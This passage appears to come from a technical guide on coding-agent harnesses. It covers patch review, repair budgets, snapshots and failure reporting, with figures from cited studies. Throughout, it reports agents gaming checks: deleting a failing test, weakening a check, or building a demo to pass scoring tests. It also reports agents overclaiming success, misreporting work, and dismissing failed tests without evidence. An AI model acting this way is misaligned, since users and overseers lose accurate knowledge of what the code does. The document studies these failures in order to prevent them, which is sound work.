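2. It reads the patch and the trace with the request removed, and describes the problem that the patch appears to solve.
3. It compares this description with the request and labels the match "same", "partial" or "different".
4. It checks the patch against the reasoning from step 1. It then approves the patch or tells the agent whether to revise the code, the reasoning or both.

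In the first imaginary run, the agent changed only `cli.py`. A reviewer who saw only that patch would probably infer that the command-line tool rejected durations with spaces. That would only partly match the request, which was about `parse_duration` itself. A reviewer who had just read the request might assume that the patch addressed it.

Li and colleagues compared RETRACE with Self-Refine, in which the model reviews the patch against the request in up to three rounds. The table gives resolution rates on SWE-bench Verified.

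| Harness and model | Tasks | No added review | Self-Refine | RETRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5 mini | 500 | 56.2% | 54.8% | 63.2% |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 500 | 75.8% | 74.0% | 79.4% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 mini | 120 | 37.5% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.5 | 120 | 62.5% | 64.2% | 70.0% |

Ordinary self-review slightly lowered the rate under mini-swe-agent but helped a great deal with GPT-5 mini under OpenHands. RETRACE did better in all four settings, though the smallest gap, between 53.3% and 56.7%, is only four tasks, and Li and colleagues ran each configuration once.

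RETRACE uses the same model to write and review the patch, so the model may misunderstand the code in the same way both times. The review can still reveal that the patch solves a different problem from the one requested, though a vague request gives the model less to compare the patch with.

The acting agent is a reasonable reviewer for most mid-run checks because it can use what it already knows and run commands to settle doubts. A separate review that hides the request makes more sense before submission, when there is a complete patch to interpret. A background observer suits long sessions in which agents often repeat themselves or drift from their instructions.

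### When an external check should replace opinion

If a program can check something, the agent's opinion should not overrule the result. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failed attempts by coding agents. In at least 43 of them, a test that later failed in grading had already appeared in the agent's own test output, and was still failing the last time it appeared there. A harness could have found these failures in the output and blocked the submission unless the agent showed that they predated its changes.

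A passing test is weaker evidence. In 184 failed attempts in the same study, the agent claimed success after its last test run passed. In 93 of these, it had run the repository's own test suite. *Done, But Still Working* reports a similar problem in 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B. Even when the agent ran the file or module that contained the hidden tests and its own check passed, 28% of the patches failed. The agent's copy did not include the tests added for grading.

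Tests can be even less informative when an agent builds on its own faulty code. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents add features to a project in stages. Only 52.7% of the stages that ended with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests for the new feature. After a failed stage, that share fell to 24.5%, and agents did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of these stages.

The agent should keep working on a failed external check or report it, and should continue its review even if the check passes. The most useful test comes from the request itself, such as a direct call to `parse_duration("1h 30m")`, and fails on the old code but passes on the new code. If the agent writes the test only after finishing the patch, it may build the same misunderstanding into both.

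Some requirements are hard to test. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that had to write a software library and could use the scoring tests as they worked. They passed the tests by putting the required behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program, while the library was unused or missing. For a task like this, a reviewer still has to read the patch and confirm that the code the user asked for is what runs.

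## Limiting repair attempts

When a check finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it, but the fix may fail or cause a new problem. A repair budget limits how many attempts it may make. In AdaMAST, the budget is three attempts, after which the agent must report whatever is still wrong. Cemri and colleagues chose this limit without comparing it with any others.

If the limit is too low, the agent gives up on repairs that one more attempt would have completed. If it is too high, the agent uses more compute and has more chances to damage working code.

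### What counts as an attempt

A workable definition of a repair attempt is one set of changes to the patch followed by one rerun of the check that found the problem, such as a failing test. Running a test that the agent had skipped does not count as an attempt, because it does not change the patch.

Without a definition like this, retries can go uncounted. If an agent edits a file five times in one turn, rerunning a failing test after each edit, a harness that counts turns will record one attempt. The agent may also report all five edits as a single repair.

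A single reported "attempt" can also include several retries. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) tested a repair agent on 60 real bugs in servers that connect language models to outside tools. The agent fixed 34 bugs on its first attempt, but within that attempt it could submit up to eight versions of its patch to the scoring program and see the output each time. The first version passed for only 17 of the 34 bugs, and the other 17 fixes took one to four revisions.

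Their harness has two rules that make revisions easier to count. It does not retest an unchanged patch. If the agent changes the patch but doesn't request a test within four replies, the harness tests it anyway. The agent can still run the project's own tests between submissions, so the count leaves out some retries.

A limit on repair attempts can also reset during a run. AdaMAST's limit applies to each check, so a SWE-agent run with three checkpoints could include nine repair attempts. In Claude Code, checkpoints follow tool calls, so a limit per check doesn't cap the total for the run. The same problem may also return under another failure code and be allowed a new set of attempts. The harness therefore needs one counter for each problem and another for the whole run. Claude Code's built-in limit on continuations can't replace these counters, because any tool call resets it.

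### When repairs do not converge

Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, describes what can happen when a budget keeps restarting. A multi-agent system wrote tests for the web interface of a large business application, ran them and repaired the ones that failed, without human help. Lee analysed 300 consecutive reports spanning 126 days and sorted the tests into ten scenario families, such as navigation or status changes. All the remaining tests eventually passed in seven families, but the other three did not converge.

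One of those three families produced 113 consecutive reports with no runnable tests. The agent assigned to write the code kept returning output that the system could not extract code from. The system limited retries to 16 per cycle, but new cycles kept starting. The other two families had only six reports each and no recorded retries, so they provide little evidence about repair loops.

More retries could not have helped in the 113 reports, because the repair agent had no test to repair. A harness can catch this by checking whether each attempt has produced something it can run, and stopping after two attempts that have not. It should also separate faults in the environment from faults in the code, because rewriting a test does not make a server respond faster. Timeouts while loading pages or waiting for the environment appeared in 40% of Lee's reports.

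Two of the seven successes were not proper repairs. In one family, the system deleted a failing test case at the seventh retry and then reported that all tests passed. In another, the system changed a test at the fourth repair so that it accepted almost any value instead of requiring 5. Only five of the ten families converged without such a change.

| Scenario family | Repairs before all remaining tests passed | Change to the tests' requirements |
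|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | 0 | None reported |
| Basic interaction | 1 | None reported |
| Status transitions | 1 | None reported |
| Tab and refresh | 4 | None reported |
| Advanced features | 5 | Weakened a check |
| Detail and refresh | 6 | None reported |
| Selection and navigation | 7 | Deleted a test case |

Lee suggests a limit of six or seven retries, because that would include every family that converged. But the family that needed seven converged by deleting a test, so six is the highest number the data support. A limit of three would have prevented both the deletion and the weakened check. It would also have stopped two repairs that appear genuine, which took four and six attempts. Ten families from one application can't settle which limit is best, and Lee alone classified the outcomes.

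The study more strongly supports protecting the tests. Lee recommends that a person approve any repair that weakens a check or reduces the number of tests. In a coding agent's harness, a script can compare the test files before and after each attempt. It can reject deletions and require a reason when an expected value changes, since some tasks call for new behaviour.

### How agents overwrite correct fixes

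An agent can also find the right fix and then undo it. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,758 runs by seven models under three harnesses. It focused on 914 failed SWE-agent runs on SWE-bench Verified in which the agent had edited the right functions but submitted a wrong patch. In 39.7% of these runs, the agent reached the right code and then abandoned or spoiled its own progress, which the paper calls coherence collapse.

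Most of these cases (266 runs) were "confused thrashing", in which the agent edited the right file at least three times but none of the edits survived in the final patch. In the other 97 runs, one of the agent's edits closely resembled the reference patch (the project developers' own fix), but a later edit overwrote or broke it, typically six steps afterwards.

In five of the 97 runs, the agent had written a patch that matched the reference patch apart from details such as spacing. One of these agents, running on Qwen3-32B, had to make Django check that a text field has a maximum length before enforcing it. It made this change at step 34. Fourteen steps later, it tried to make the same change again but replaced a larger block of code, deleting a neighbouring line that the field needed. The patch it submitted contained only a scratch script.

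Kim and colleagues extracted the five lost patches and ran the benchmark's tests on them, and all five passed. A snapshot of the files would therefore have preserved a correct solution in each run.

In practice, a harness would still have needed a way to choose which snapshot to submit. Kim and colleagues found the five runs by comparing edits with the reference patch, which an agent never has access to. Those five are also only about 0.5% of the 914 failures. Another 25 runs came close to the reference patch, and the researchers estimate that snapshots could recover at most 30 of the 97 runs. They could not reliably test those 25 because their method of reconstructing the patches introduced errors.

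The two patterns need different measures. Thrashing affected 10.5% of the shortest quarter of the runs and 52.9% of the longest quarter, so a limit on attempts could end many of these runs sooner, although it wouldn't supply the right fix. The loss of nearly correct edits stayed at about 10% to 11% regardless of run length. An agent can overwrite a good fix on its next edit, so a limit of three attempts wouldn't prevent that loss.

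### Keeping the best version

The harness can combine a repair budget with snapshots:

1. Before the first repair, it saves the files and records which tests pass.
2. After each attempt, it runs the same tests again, along with the check that found the problem.
3. If the attempt solved a problem and every test that passed before still passes, it saves the new version as the best so far.
4. If not, it restores the best version and tells the agent what it has restored and why.
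5. It stops when no known problem remains or the budget runs out, and submits the best version.

The agent needs the message in step 4 because its conversation still describes the discarded edits. In one of the thrashing runs that Kim and colleagues describe, two edits failed because the agent tried to replace text that its earlier edits had changed. The agent then gave up on the right file and edited an unrelated one.

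Suppose we apply the procedure to the first imaginary run, where the agent had removed spaces from everything the user typed. A check before submission finds that the command-line tool can't open files with spaces in their names, and that a direct call to `parse_duration("1h 30m")` still raises an error.

| Version | Direct call | Full test suite | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | Error | File-name test fails | Saves it |
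| Attempt 1: remove spaces only from the duration in `cli.py` | Error | All tests pass | Saves it as the best version |
| Attempt 2: remove every space in `duration.py` | 5400 | A new failure: "1 0m" should be invalid but now means ten minutes | Restores attempt 1 |
| Attempt 3: allow spaces only between units in `duration.py` | 5400 | All tests pass | Saves and submits it |

Without the snapshot, the third attempt would have started from the second attempt's faulty code. The agent still learned from the second attempt which spaces it must not remove. With a budget of two attempts, the harness would have submitted the first, which does no new damage but leaves the reported bug in place, and the final report would have had to list the bug as unfixed.

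Some people might prefer the second attempt, since it fixes the reported bug and breaks only an unusual input. The rule in step 3 is deliberately cautious. A team can choose another rule, but it should do so before the run, so that the choice isn't biased toward a particular patch.

Choosing the version that passes the most tests is simpler, but it can select the wrong one. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that turns a written procedure for handling warehouse alarms into small programs. A model writes each program, tests it on labelled cases and repairs it for up to three rounds. The system keeps the version that passes the most cases.

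One step of the procedure required a five-minute average. The first version of the program computed this but handled the start of the period wrongly, and it failed six cases. A later repair used a ten-minute average instead, which failed fewer cases but no longer followed the procedure. A harness that compares only scores would select the later version, so the agent should also compare the changed lines with the original request before accepting a repair.

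Testing every version also takes time. Kim and colleagues estimate that running the relevant tests after every edit could multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40. Testing only at the end of each repair attempt is much faster, but it can miss a correct version that existed briefly during the attempt.

### What each further attempt adds

Taraghi and colleagues' study of server bugs gives the clearest figures on repeated runs. If the agent failed to fix a bug, they let it start again up to twice, each time with the original code and an empty conversation.

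| Run | Bugs left to fix | Newly fixed | Share fixed | Cost per newly fixed bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 34 | 57% | $0.13 |
| Second | 26 | 5 | 19% | $0.51 |
| Third | 21 | 2 | 10% | $1.06 |

The returns fell partly because the easier bugs were already fixed. They also differed by type of bug. Both fixes in the third run were in configuration or packaging, where the agent had at first fixed only two of 12 bugs. That run fixed no further bugs in the servers' running behaviour.

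Feedback within a run may help more than extra runs. A simpler agent had the same model and spending limits but, unlike the main agent, received no results from the scoring program while it worked. It fixed 18 bugs in its first run, five more in its second and three more in its third, for a total of 26. The main agent fixed 34 in one run. It also had special tools for this kind of server, so feedback explains only part of the gap. But ten of the 16 bugs that only the main agent fixed in its first run required at least one revision after a failed test.

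Of the 17 bugs fixed after revision in the first run, nine needed one revision and eight needed two to four. A limit of one revision would have lost almost half of these repairs. During development, Taraghi and colleagues had allowed three submissions per run. They raised the limit to eight, and the number of replies from 18 to 30, because some patches were still improving when the run ended.

The submission limit rarely stopped the agent on the 19 bugs it never fixed. Of the 57 runs on these bugs, 49 ended at the limit of 30 replies and only four used all eight submissions. Some patches removed a symptom by disabling the feature behind it. In one case, a background function was competing with the server for input. The agent deleted the function, but the server needed it to detect when to shut down.

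These returns are probably higher than most coding agents can expect, because the feedback came from the same program that decided whether a bug was fixed. An agent working on an ordinary task has no test that reliable.

The quality of the information given to the model also made a large difference in a study at Amazon. Kujanpää and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to compare three ways of repairing a program, each limited to three rounds. They also varied whether the model saw a trace of an agent carrying out the same step on live data. The trace included the agent's code and whether its answer was right. The table gives the share of programs that passed every case in a separate test set.

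| Repair method | Without the trace | With the trace |
|---|---|---|
| No reflection: repair directly from the failed cases | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Reflection: write a diagnosis, then repair | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Branching: try three diagnoses and keep the best result | 94.3% | 94.4% |

Reflection without the trace did no better than direct repair, and possibly a little worse. Adding the trace improved reflection by four percentage points. It gave the model working code and a known result to reason from, so the model wasted fewer rounds on wrong explanations. The trace barely helped branching, presumably because one of the three diagnoses was often right without it.

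More rounds helped only some methods. Without the trace, reflection took ten rounds to reach the 94.3% that branching reached in three, while direct repair levelled off at about 92.5% because it kept repeating the same mistakes. But with another model, GLM-4.7, and no trace, a single branch over four rounds scored higher than three branches over three rounds (89.3% compared with 87.0%) and used about a third fewer tokens.

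These programs were short and had 100 to 200 labelled cases each, far more guidance than a typical bug report provides. The pattern still fits the earlier evidence that revising an answer without new information is much like generating it again. Before a second attempt, the agent should have something new, such as the full error message, the result of a smaller test or a different explanation of the fault. Otherwise, another attempt is unlikely to be worthwhile.

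It is less clear whether the agent should continue in the same conversation or start a new one. A new conversation removes the reasoning that led to the failed repair, but also what the agent learned from it. The server study does not settle this because it did not include a comparison in which the agent had extra time in the old conversation. Restoring the files but keeping a short note about the failed attempt is a reasonable compromise.

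### Limits that guarantee a stop

A counter in the harness guarantees that repair will end. Another way is to insist on measurable progress. Post-SQLFix, a method for repairing SQL code, accepts a repair only if it reduces the number of rule violations. If the code starts with V₀ violations, the accepted repairs produce a falling series:

V₀ > V₁ > V₂ > … ≥ 0

Violation counts are whole numbers and can't go below zero, so the method can accept at most V₀ repairs, or four for code that starts with four violations. To guarantee that the loop halts, the method must also limit rejected repairs, since a model could keep proposing useless ones forever.

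The proof shows only that the loop stops. If the code has two violations left and no proposed repair removes either, the process ends with both still there. A lower count also doesn't always mean better code. Deleting the failing test in Lee's study reduced the number of failures, and so did the ten-minute average at Amazon. Both changes could satisfy a rule based only on the count. The agent must therefore not be able to change the checks, and the checks need to cover what the user asked for.

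A rule of this kind can also reject useful work if the harness applies it too early. Suppose an agent moves a function to another file and has to update five imports. The number of errors rises after the move and falls as the agent updates each import. The harness can avoid the problem by comparing the counts at the end of the attempt.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) adds limits on spending, which are useful because attempts vary widely in cost. One may change a single line, while another runs a 15-minute test suite several times. If every attempt costs at least c and the budget is B, the agent can complete at most B / c attempts. With a budget of $2 and a minimum of $0.25 per attempt, that is at most eight.

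A spending limit can interrupt a repair and leave the files broken. The harness should then restore the best version. It should also reserve enough of the budget for the last test run and for writing the report, because the agent can't write it after reaching the limit. The harness should reserve time in the same way when a run has a time limit. In the Claude Code experiments, Cemri and colleagues stopped each run after 30 minutes, even if the agent hadn't used all three attempts.

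### When repair does more harm than good

Whether repair helps overall depends on how many wrong patches it fixes and how many correct ones it breaks. The expected change in the share of correct patches is

change = w · d · r − (1 − w) · f · b

where

- w is the share of patches that are wrong before the check,
- d is the share of wrong patches in which the check detects a problem,
- r is the share of those detected that the agent repairs,
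- f is the share of correct patches that the check wrongly flags, and
- b is the share of those flagged that the agent then breaks.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent writes 1,000 patches, of which 360 are wrong. The check detects half of the wrong ones, or 180, and the agent repairs 40% of these. The 72 repairs raise the share of correct patches by 7.2 percentage points.

The other 640 patches were correct from the start. The table compares a careful reviewer with one that raises an alarm about almost everything.

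| | Careful reviewer | Overcautious reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches repaired | 72 | 72 |
| Correct patches flagged | 192 (30%) | 576 (90%) |
| Flagged patches broken | 19 (10%) | 86 (15%) |
| Loss | 1.9 points | 8.6 points |
| Net change | +5.3 points | −1.4 points |

Both reviewers lead to the same number of successful repairs, so counting only those would hide the difference between them. The overcautious reviewer leaves the agent worse off than having no check. The experiment with finished mathematics attempts suggests that a review that works through every failure code in turn may make an agent overcautious.

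If the rates stayed the same, a second round with the careful reviewer would add 4.1 points and a third would add 3.1. The gains shrink because each round has fewer wrong patches to repair and more correct ones to damage. The process would level off when 87% of the patches were correct, because gains and losses would then be equal. With the overcautious reviewer, the share of correct patches would fall from 64% towards 60%. Actual gains would probably shrink faster, since the agent tends to fix the easiest problems first.

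Suppose tests reveal half of the damage that follows the overcautious reviewer's false alarms, and the harness restores those patches from snapshots. The loss falls from 8.6 to 4.3 points, and the net change becomes a gain of 2.9 points. Better tests may therefore help more than a larger repair budget, because they reduce the harm from each attempt and give the agent better information for the next one.

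### Choosing a limit

Three attempts is a reasonable starting limit when a test can show whether each repair worked. In the server study, just over half of the repairs that succeeded after a failed test needed only one revision, and none needed more than four. The table lists suggested adjustments for other situations, based on the studies above, but nobody has compared these limits in a coding agent.

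| Situation | Suggested limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable test identifies the problem | Three attempts, or up to six if each one solves part of it | Some genuine repairs in Lee's study took four or six |
| Only the agent's own review identifies the problem | One attempt, which the harness keeps only if new evidence supports it | Without outside information, GPT-4's answers became less accurate with each round of review |
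| Two attempts end in the same error and the agent has no new explanation | Stop | Further attempts are likely to repeat the mistake |
| A service is down or the agent lacks a permission | No changes to the code | The patch is not the cause |

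## Reporting what was not fixed

When an agent stops at its repair limit, the user may not know what is still broken. AdaMAST requires the agent to report the remaining problems in that case and forbids it from claiming success.

### Why a limit needs this rule

Without a rule to report what was not fixed, an agent that runs out of attempts can end with the same message as an agent that succeeded. The user then doesn't learn which test fails, which repairs did not work or how to reproduce the problem. The next person or agent to work on the code starts with a mistaken view of its state.

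*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real session in which a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent didn't find the cause until the user objected. Its code discarded every block of SQL because each block began with a comment.

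The researchers followed 286 cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected it. Resolving each case took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of agent time (medians: three messages and 5.6 minutes). These figures leave out the time users spent reading and testing, and the false claims that nobody noticed.

Training can give an agent a reason to make such claims. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for work that a grader accepts as successful, *a* for honestly admitting failure and nothing for a false claim that the grader detects. If the grader accepts a false claim with probability *q*, claiming success pays better on average whenever

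q > a

If admitting failure earns nothing, any chance of fooling the grader makes the false claim more rewarding.

### How often agents misreport their work

Yang and colleagues also took a random sample of 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond them, and 57 reports contained three or more such claims.

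To see what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers classified 339 claims from the challenged cases. Some fit more than one category.

| Problem | Share | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | "All changes are in place", although two forms still lacked the requested dropdown | A test of the requested behaviour |
| Misreported observation | 13% | "All clean", based on output filtered down to a summary line | The full result of the check |
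| Faulty explanation | 12% | A component named as the cause of silent audio, with no test that isolated it | A label that marks the cause as suspected |
| Misattributed evidence | 8% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a check of the previous version | The version that the check tested |

Many of these claims accompanied real work. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the changes never reached the pull request the user wanted to update.

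*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how often agents fail to report that they left files unread in a review. The researchers gave 12 models up to five file-review tasks and asked them to state how they had scoped the review. A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it. In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 53% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27% it did not disclose the gap. The combined rate of false claims and non-disclosure ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

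The false claims also hid real defects. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted the gap missed even more (77%), but their users knew the review was incomplete.

The 80% total is probably too high for ordinary bug fixes. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour. The 37% from real sessions is a better guide to everyday use.

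Developers also look for this fault in their own models. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards, its published reports on model tests, include scores for "false completion claims" by the Claude 5 models. According to one of these cards, Opus 5 can pass on a sub-agent's claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours in coding work.

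Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build and improve other agents, the agents claimed completion in all nine final reports that lacked support. None of the 21 reports in which agents admitted failure or partial completion contradicted the record. In one of those nine unsupported reports, GPT-5.6 Sol said that its final program produced the required output, although the submitted file differed from every version it had run.

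### What the B.7 count shows

In the AdaMAST experiments, the reporting rule did not visibly reduce B.7, the code for passing off a partial test run as overall success. Cemri and colleagues counted the codes that fired in one round of 50 Claude Code runs per condition. Their table also gives a combined count for the related codes B.8 to B.11, which cover ignoring errors, misreading test results, claiming actions the agent never took, and carrying on after a tool has failed.

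| Condition | Runs with B.7 | Firings of B.8 to B.11 |
|---|---|---|
| No list and no reporting rule | 21 | 8 |
| MAST list with the rule | 17 | 2 |
| AdaMAST list with the rule | 23 | 3 |

With so few runs, the change in B.7 from no list to AdaMAST could plausibly be anything from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 23. A modest effect in either direction is therefore possible, but a halving of the fault is unlikely. The related codes appeared less often with either list than with no list, but the numbers are too small for a firm conclusion.

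The count is also a weak test of the rule. An agent that runs one test file, sees it pass and stops has no failed repairs, so it never reaches the limit that triggers the required report. The count does not separate these runs from runs that used all three attempts. GPT-5 also read each run only once and had to judge which tests were enough. For a small fix in a project as large as Django, running only the relevant tests may be sensible, and the agent's only mistake may be saying "all tests pass".

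Including B.7 in the AdaMAST list in the agent's context was not enough to prevent the fault, which still occurred in 23 of the 50 runs. A team should therefore require a report at the end of every run, not only after failed repairs, and should not rely on the agent to describe its own test coverage.

### When agents dismiss a failing test

An agent can also mention a failed test and explain it away. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages of feature work ended with the agent's own test failing. In 321 of them (87%), the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or already existed. It had run the same test on the code from the start of the stage in only 23 of those cases.

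The study sorts such dismissals by their evidence:

- A **supported** dismissal has a baseline test behind it, which shows that the same test failed before the change.
- An **unverified** dismissal has no such test.
- A **contradicted** dismissal conflicts with the trace, for example because the test passed before the agent's edits.

An agent may be right to dismiss a self-test failure even when it hasn't verified the dismissal. Stages that ended with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests for the new feature 45% of the time, not far below the 53% for stages that ended with a passing one. The report should therefore list the failure and label the dismissal as unverified, so the user can decide what to do.

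The harness can run the baseline test itself. It saves the starting commit, checks out that version in a separate folder and runs the failing test there. It must make sure the test imports the old code, because a development install may still point to the edited files.

In a long session, the baseline should be the code from before the agent's first edit, because the agent's earlier edits may have caused a failure that already existed at the start of a later stage.

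### Training agents to admit faults

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce false claims, though the experiment did not test either. Graders may be unable to tell finished work from a convincing summary, so that models learn to write the summary. Or the training tasks may be so easy that models always finish them. In that case, a model that has learned to report completion behaves like one that has learned to complete the work, until it meets a long or tedious task.

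OpenAI's account of its o3 model gives some support to the first explanation. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders rewarding attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure.

The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, they still claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 94%. These results don't show that the training failed, because there is no version of the same models without it to compare them with. The tasks also differ, and a model may learn to admit that it cannot open a missing file without learning to admit that it skipped 20 files it could have read. But a team can't assume that such training has solved the problem for ordinary work.

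### When software records a used-up budget as a pass

Even if the agent is honest, the software around it can keep a failure from being reported. *WeVisCut* (Mu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turns a narration script into a video. In the paper's example run, a quality check rejected all 30 shots. When the agent reached the limit of two repairs, the harness sent it a message that "current quality is treated as passing". The agent's next request listed all 30 shots as approved.

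The harness refused that request because the agent had not yet rendered any shots or added music. Once the agent had done both, the harness delivered the video with a record that showed no validation errors. The agent never called the quality check again, so the final record no longer included the 30 rejections.

The rejections were doubtful too. Two of the five criteria could not be scored before the shots existed, and later checks returned the old verdict without evaluating anything again. The correct result was therefore "inconclusive" rather than a pass or a failure. Mu and colleagues make a similar distinction in the separate software that scores finished videos, which records an error code instead of a poor score if a file is missing or the scoring service fails.

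Sarajčić (2026), in *The agent said it ran the checks*, reports that the `codex exec` command can return the success code 0 after a `Stop` hook has reached its limit on failed checks. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* recommends this command for automated pipelines and pre-merge checks. A pipeline that relies on the exit code could therefore accept a patch that failed its tests.

The `before-stop.sh` script shown earlier has the same weakness, because it lets the agent finish on the second attempt even if the tests still fail. Martinelli (2026), in *Hooks That Stop the Agent From Claiming "Done"*, uses a hook with the same exception and points out that the transcript still shows no successful run, but this helps only if someone reads it.

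A pipeline can avoid the problem by running the tests itself after the agent has finished:

```bash
codex exec "$task"
timeout 900 python -m pytest -q --junitxml=agent-tests.xml
case $? in
  0)       status=passed ;;
  1)       status=failed ;;
  2|5|124) status=inconclusive ;;
  *)       status=checker_error ;;
esac
echo "$status" > agent-status.txt
[ "$status" = passed ]
```

This version runs on Linux. Pytest returns 2 if it is interrupted, which includes failing to import a test file, and 5 if it finds no tests. The `timeout` command returns 124 when time runs out. The last line makes the pipeline step fail unless the tests passed. An inconclusive result also has to stop the pipeline, because a faulty patch can cause an import error or an endless loop.

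### What the report should contain

A useful report lets someone continue the work without reading the whole trace. The table shows which parts of the report should come from the harness, which has the records, and which from the agent, which can explain them.

| Field | Content | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Status | One of the four results below | Harness |
| Patch | The version tested and the files changed | Harness |
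| Checks run | Each command, its exit code and the number of tests | Harness |
| Checks not run | Each required check that did not run, with the reason | Harness |
| Attempts | The number used, the limit, and whether the harness kept each change | Harness |
| Leftover issues | What still goes wrong and how to reproduce it | Agent, with the failing output attached |
| Explanation | The suspected cause and the evidence for it | Agent |

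Each required check gets one of four results:

- **Passed:** the check ran on the final patch and found no problem.
- **Failed:** the check ran on the final patch and found a problem.
- **Inconclusive:** the check did not run, or its result does not settle the question.
- **Checker error:** the check itself broke, for example because a service was down.

The overall status is "passed" only if every required check passed. If any check failed, the status is "failed", even if another check broke. Reaching the repair limit changes the number of attempts in the report but never the status.

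The harness fills in most of the fields, so it can produce a report even when a time or spending limit cuts the agent off. In that case, it leaves the explanation blank and attaches the last failing output.

### Two reports on the same run

If the repairs to the first imaginary bug fix were instead limited to two attempts, the harness would submit the result of the first, which fixes the command-line tool but not `parse_duration` itself.

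The agent could describe the result like this:

> The command-line tool now accepts "1h 30m", and file names with spaces work again. All 48 tests pass.

Each statement is true, but a user would probably conclude that the reported bug is gone. An honest report on the same run makes clear that it isn't:

```text
STATUS: failed

Patch:           version 3f9c2e1; changes cli.py, adds try_it.py
Checks run:      python -m pytest -q
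                   exit 0, 48 passed
                 direct call: parse_duration("1h 30m")
                   exit 1, ValueError
Checks not run:  none
Attempts:        2 of 2
                   1. cli.py: kept
                   2. duration.py: reverted, "1 0m" became valid

Leftover issue:  parse_duration still rejects a space when other
                 code calls it directly.
Explanation:     duration.py probably needs to allow spaces only
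                 between units. I have not tried this.
```

With this report, the next person knows which file to open, which repair to avoid and which command to run to test a new one. The list of changed files also shows that a scratch script was left behind.

The status depends on the direct call being a required check. If the harness had required only the test suite, it would have recorded "passed". Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say in *Harnessing Agent Skills* that a check has to match the claimed outcome, so the required checks for a bug fix should include one that reproduces the bug.

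### Why the harness should fill in the test results

To report a test result correctly, an agent has to remember the check, run the right command, interpret the output and include the result in its final message. Sarajčić points out that any of these steps can fail while the message still looks fine. A harness that runs the command and copies the result removes most of these chances for error.

The harness needs a reliable record to copy from. Martinelli's first hooks searched the console output for signs of failure, but a review found that they missed failures when an agent ran the tests in the background, showed only the last few lines of output or sent the output elsewhere. In each case the hook treated the run as successful.

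The later version reads the result files that the test program writes. It accepts a file only if it was written after the session began and after the last change to the source files, lists at least one test and shows no failures. If the agent runs no tests, there are no new result files, and if it runs only some, the other files are out of date. An agent with permission to edit these files could still forge them, so a final run outside its control is safer.

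The harness can't fill in everything, because a test result doesn't show whether the agent's explanation is right or whether the agent updated every form the user mentioned. A second model can check the agent's claims about these things against the trace. Yang and colleagues built such a reviewer, FaithDetector, by giving GPT-6 Astra their categories of false claims and instructions for checking each category. They compared it with the same model given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

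| | False or unsupported claims found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence request | 60% | 79% |
| FaithDetector | 87% | 91% |

The test covered 2,356 claims in 409 real reports. In one report, an agent wrote that a list had "infinite scroll" when it had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected the discrepancy, while the simpler reviewer found no clear problem.

About one in 11 of FaithDetector's alarms was wrong, so a flagged claim should lead to a check or a correction, not automatically to another repair. The detector also missed 13% of the false claims, too many for it to replace the recorded test results.

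### Whether the rule encourages giving up

One objection is that an agent allowed to report failure may stop trying. The reward model from the start of this section shows when that could happen. Suppose another attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *s*, and that the agent admits failure if it doesn't succeed. Trying again then pays s + (1 − s)a − k on average, while stopping pays a. Trying again is better if

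a < 1 − k / s

The reward for admitting failure therefore has to be high enough to discourage false claims but low enough to make further work worthwhile:

q < a < 1 − k / s

As an invented example, suppose success earns a reward of 1, and each attempt succeeds 30% of the time and lowers the agent's net reward by 0.06. The reward for admitting failure must then be below 0.8. If graders accept 60% of false claims, it must also be above 0.6. If recorded test results reduce that share to 10%, any reward between 0.1 and 0.8 works. Better checking therefore lets developers encourage honesty without rewarding admitted failure nearly as much as success.

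The AdaMAST runs give no sign that agents gave up early. Code A.4, which covers unwarranted refusal or abandonment, was not triggered in any of the 100 runs with the reporting rule. If the runs were independent, a true rate above about 3% would be unlikely. But they covered the same 50 tasks twice, and many of the agents may never have reached a point where giving up was an option.

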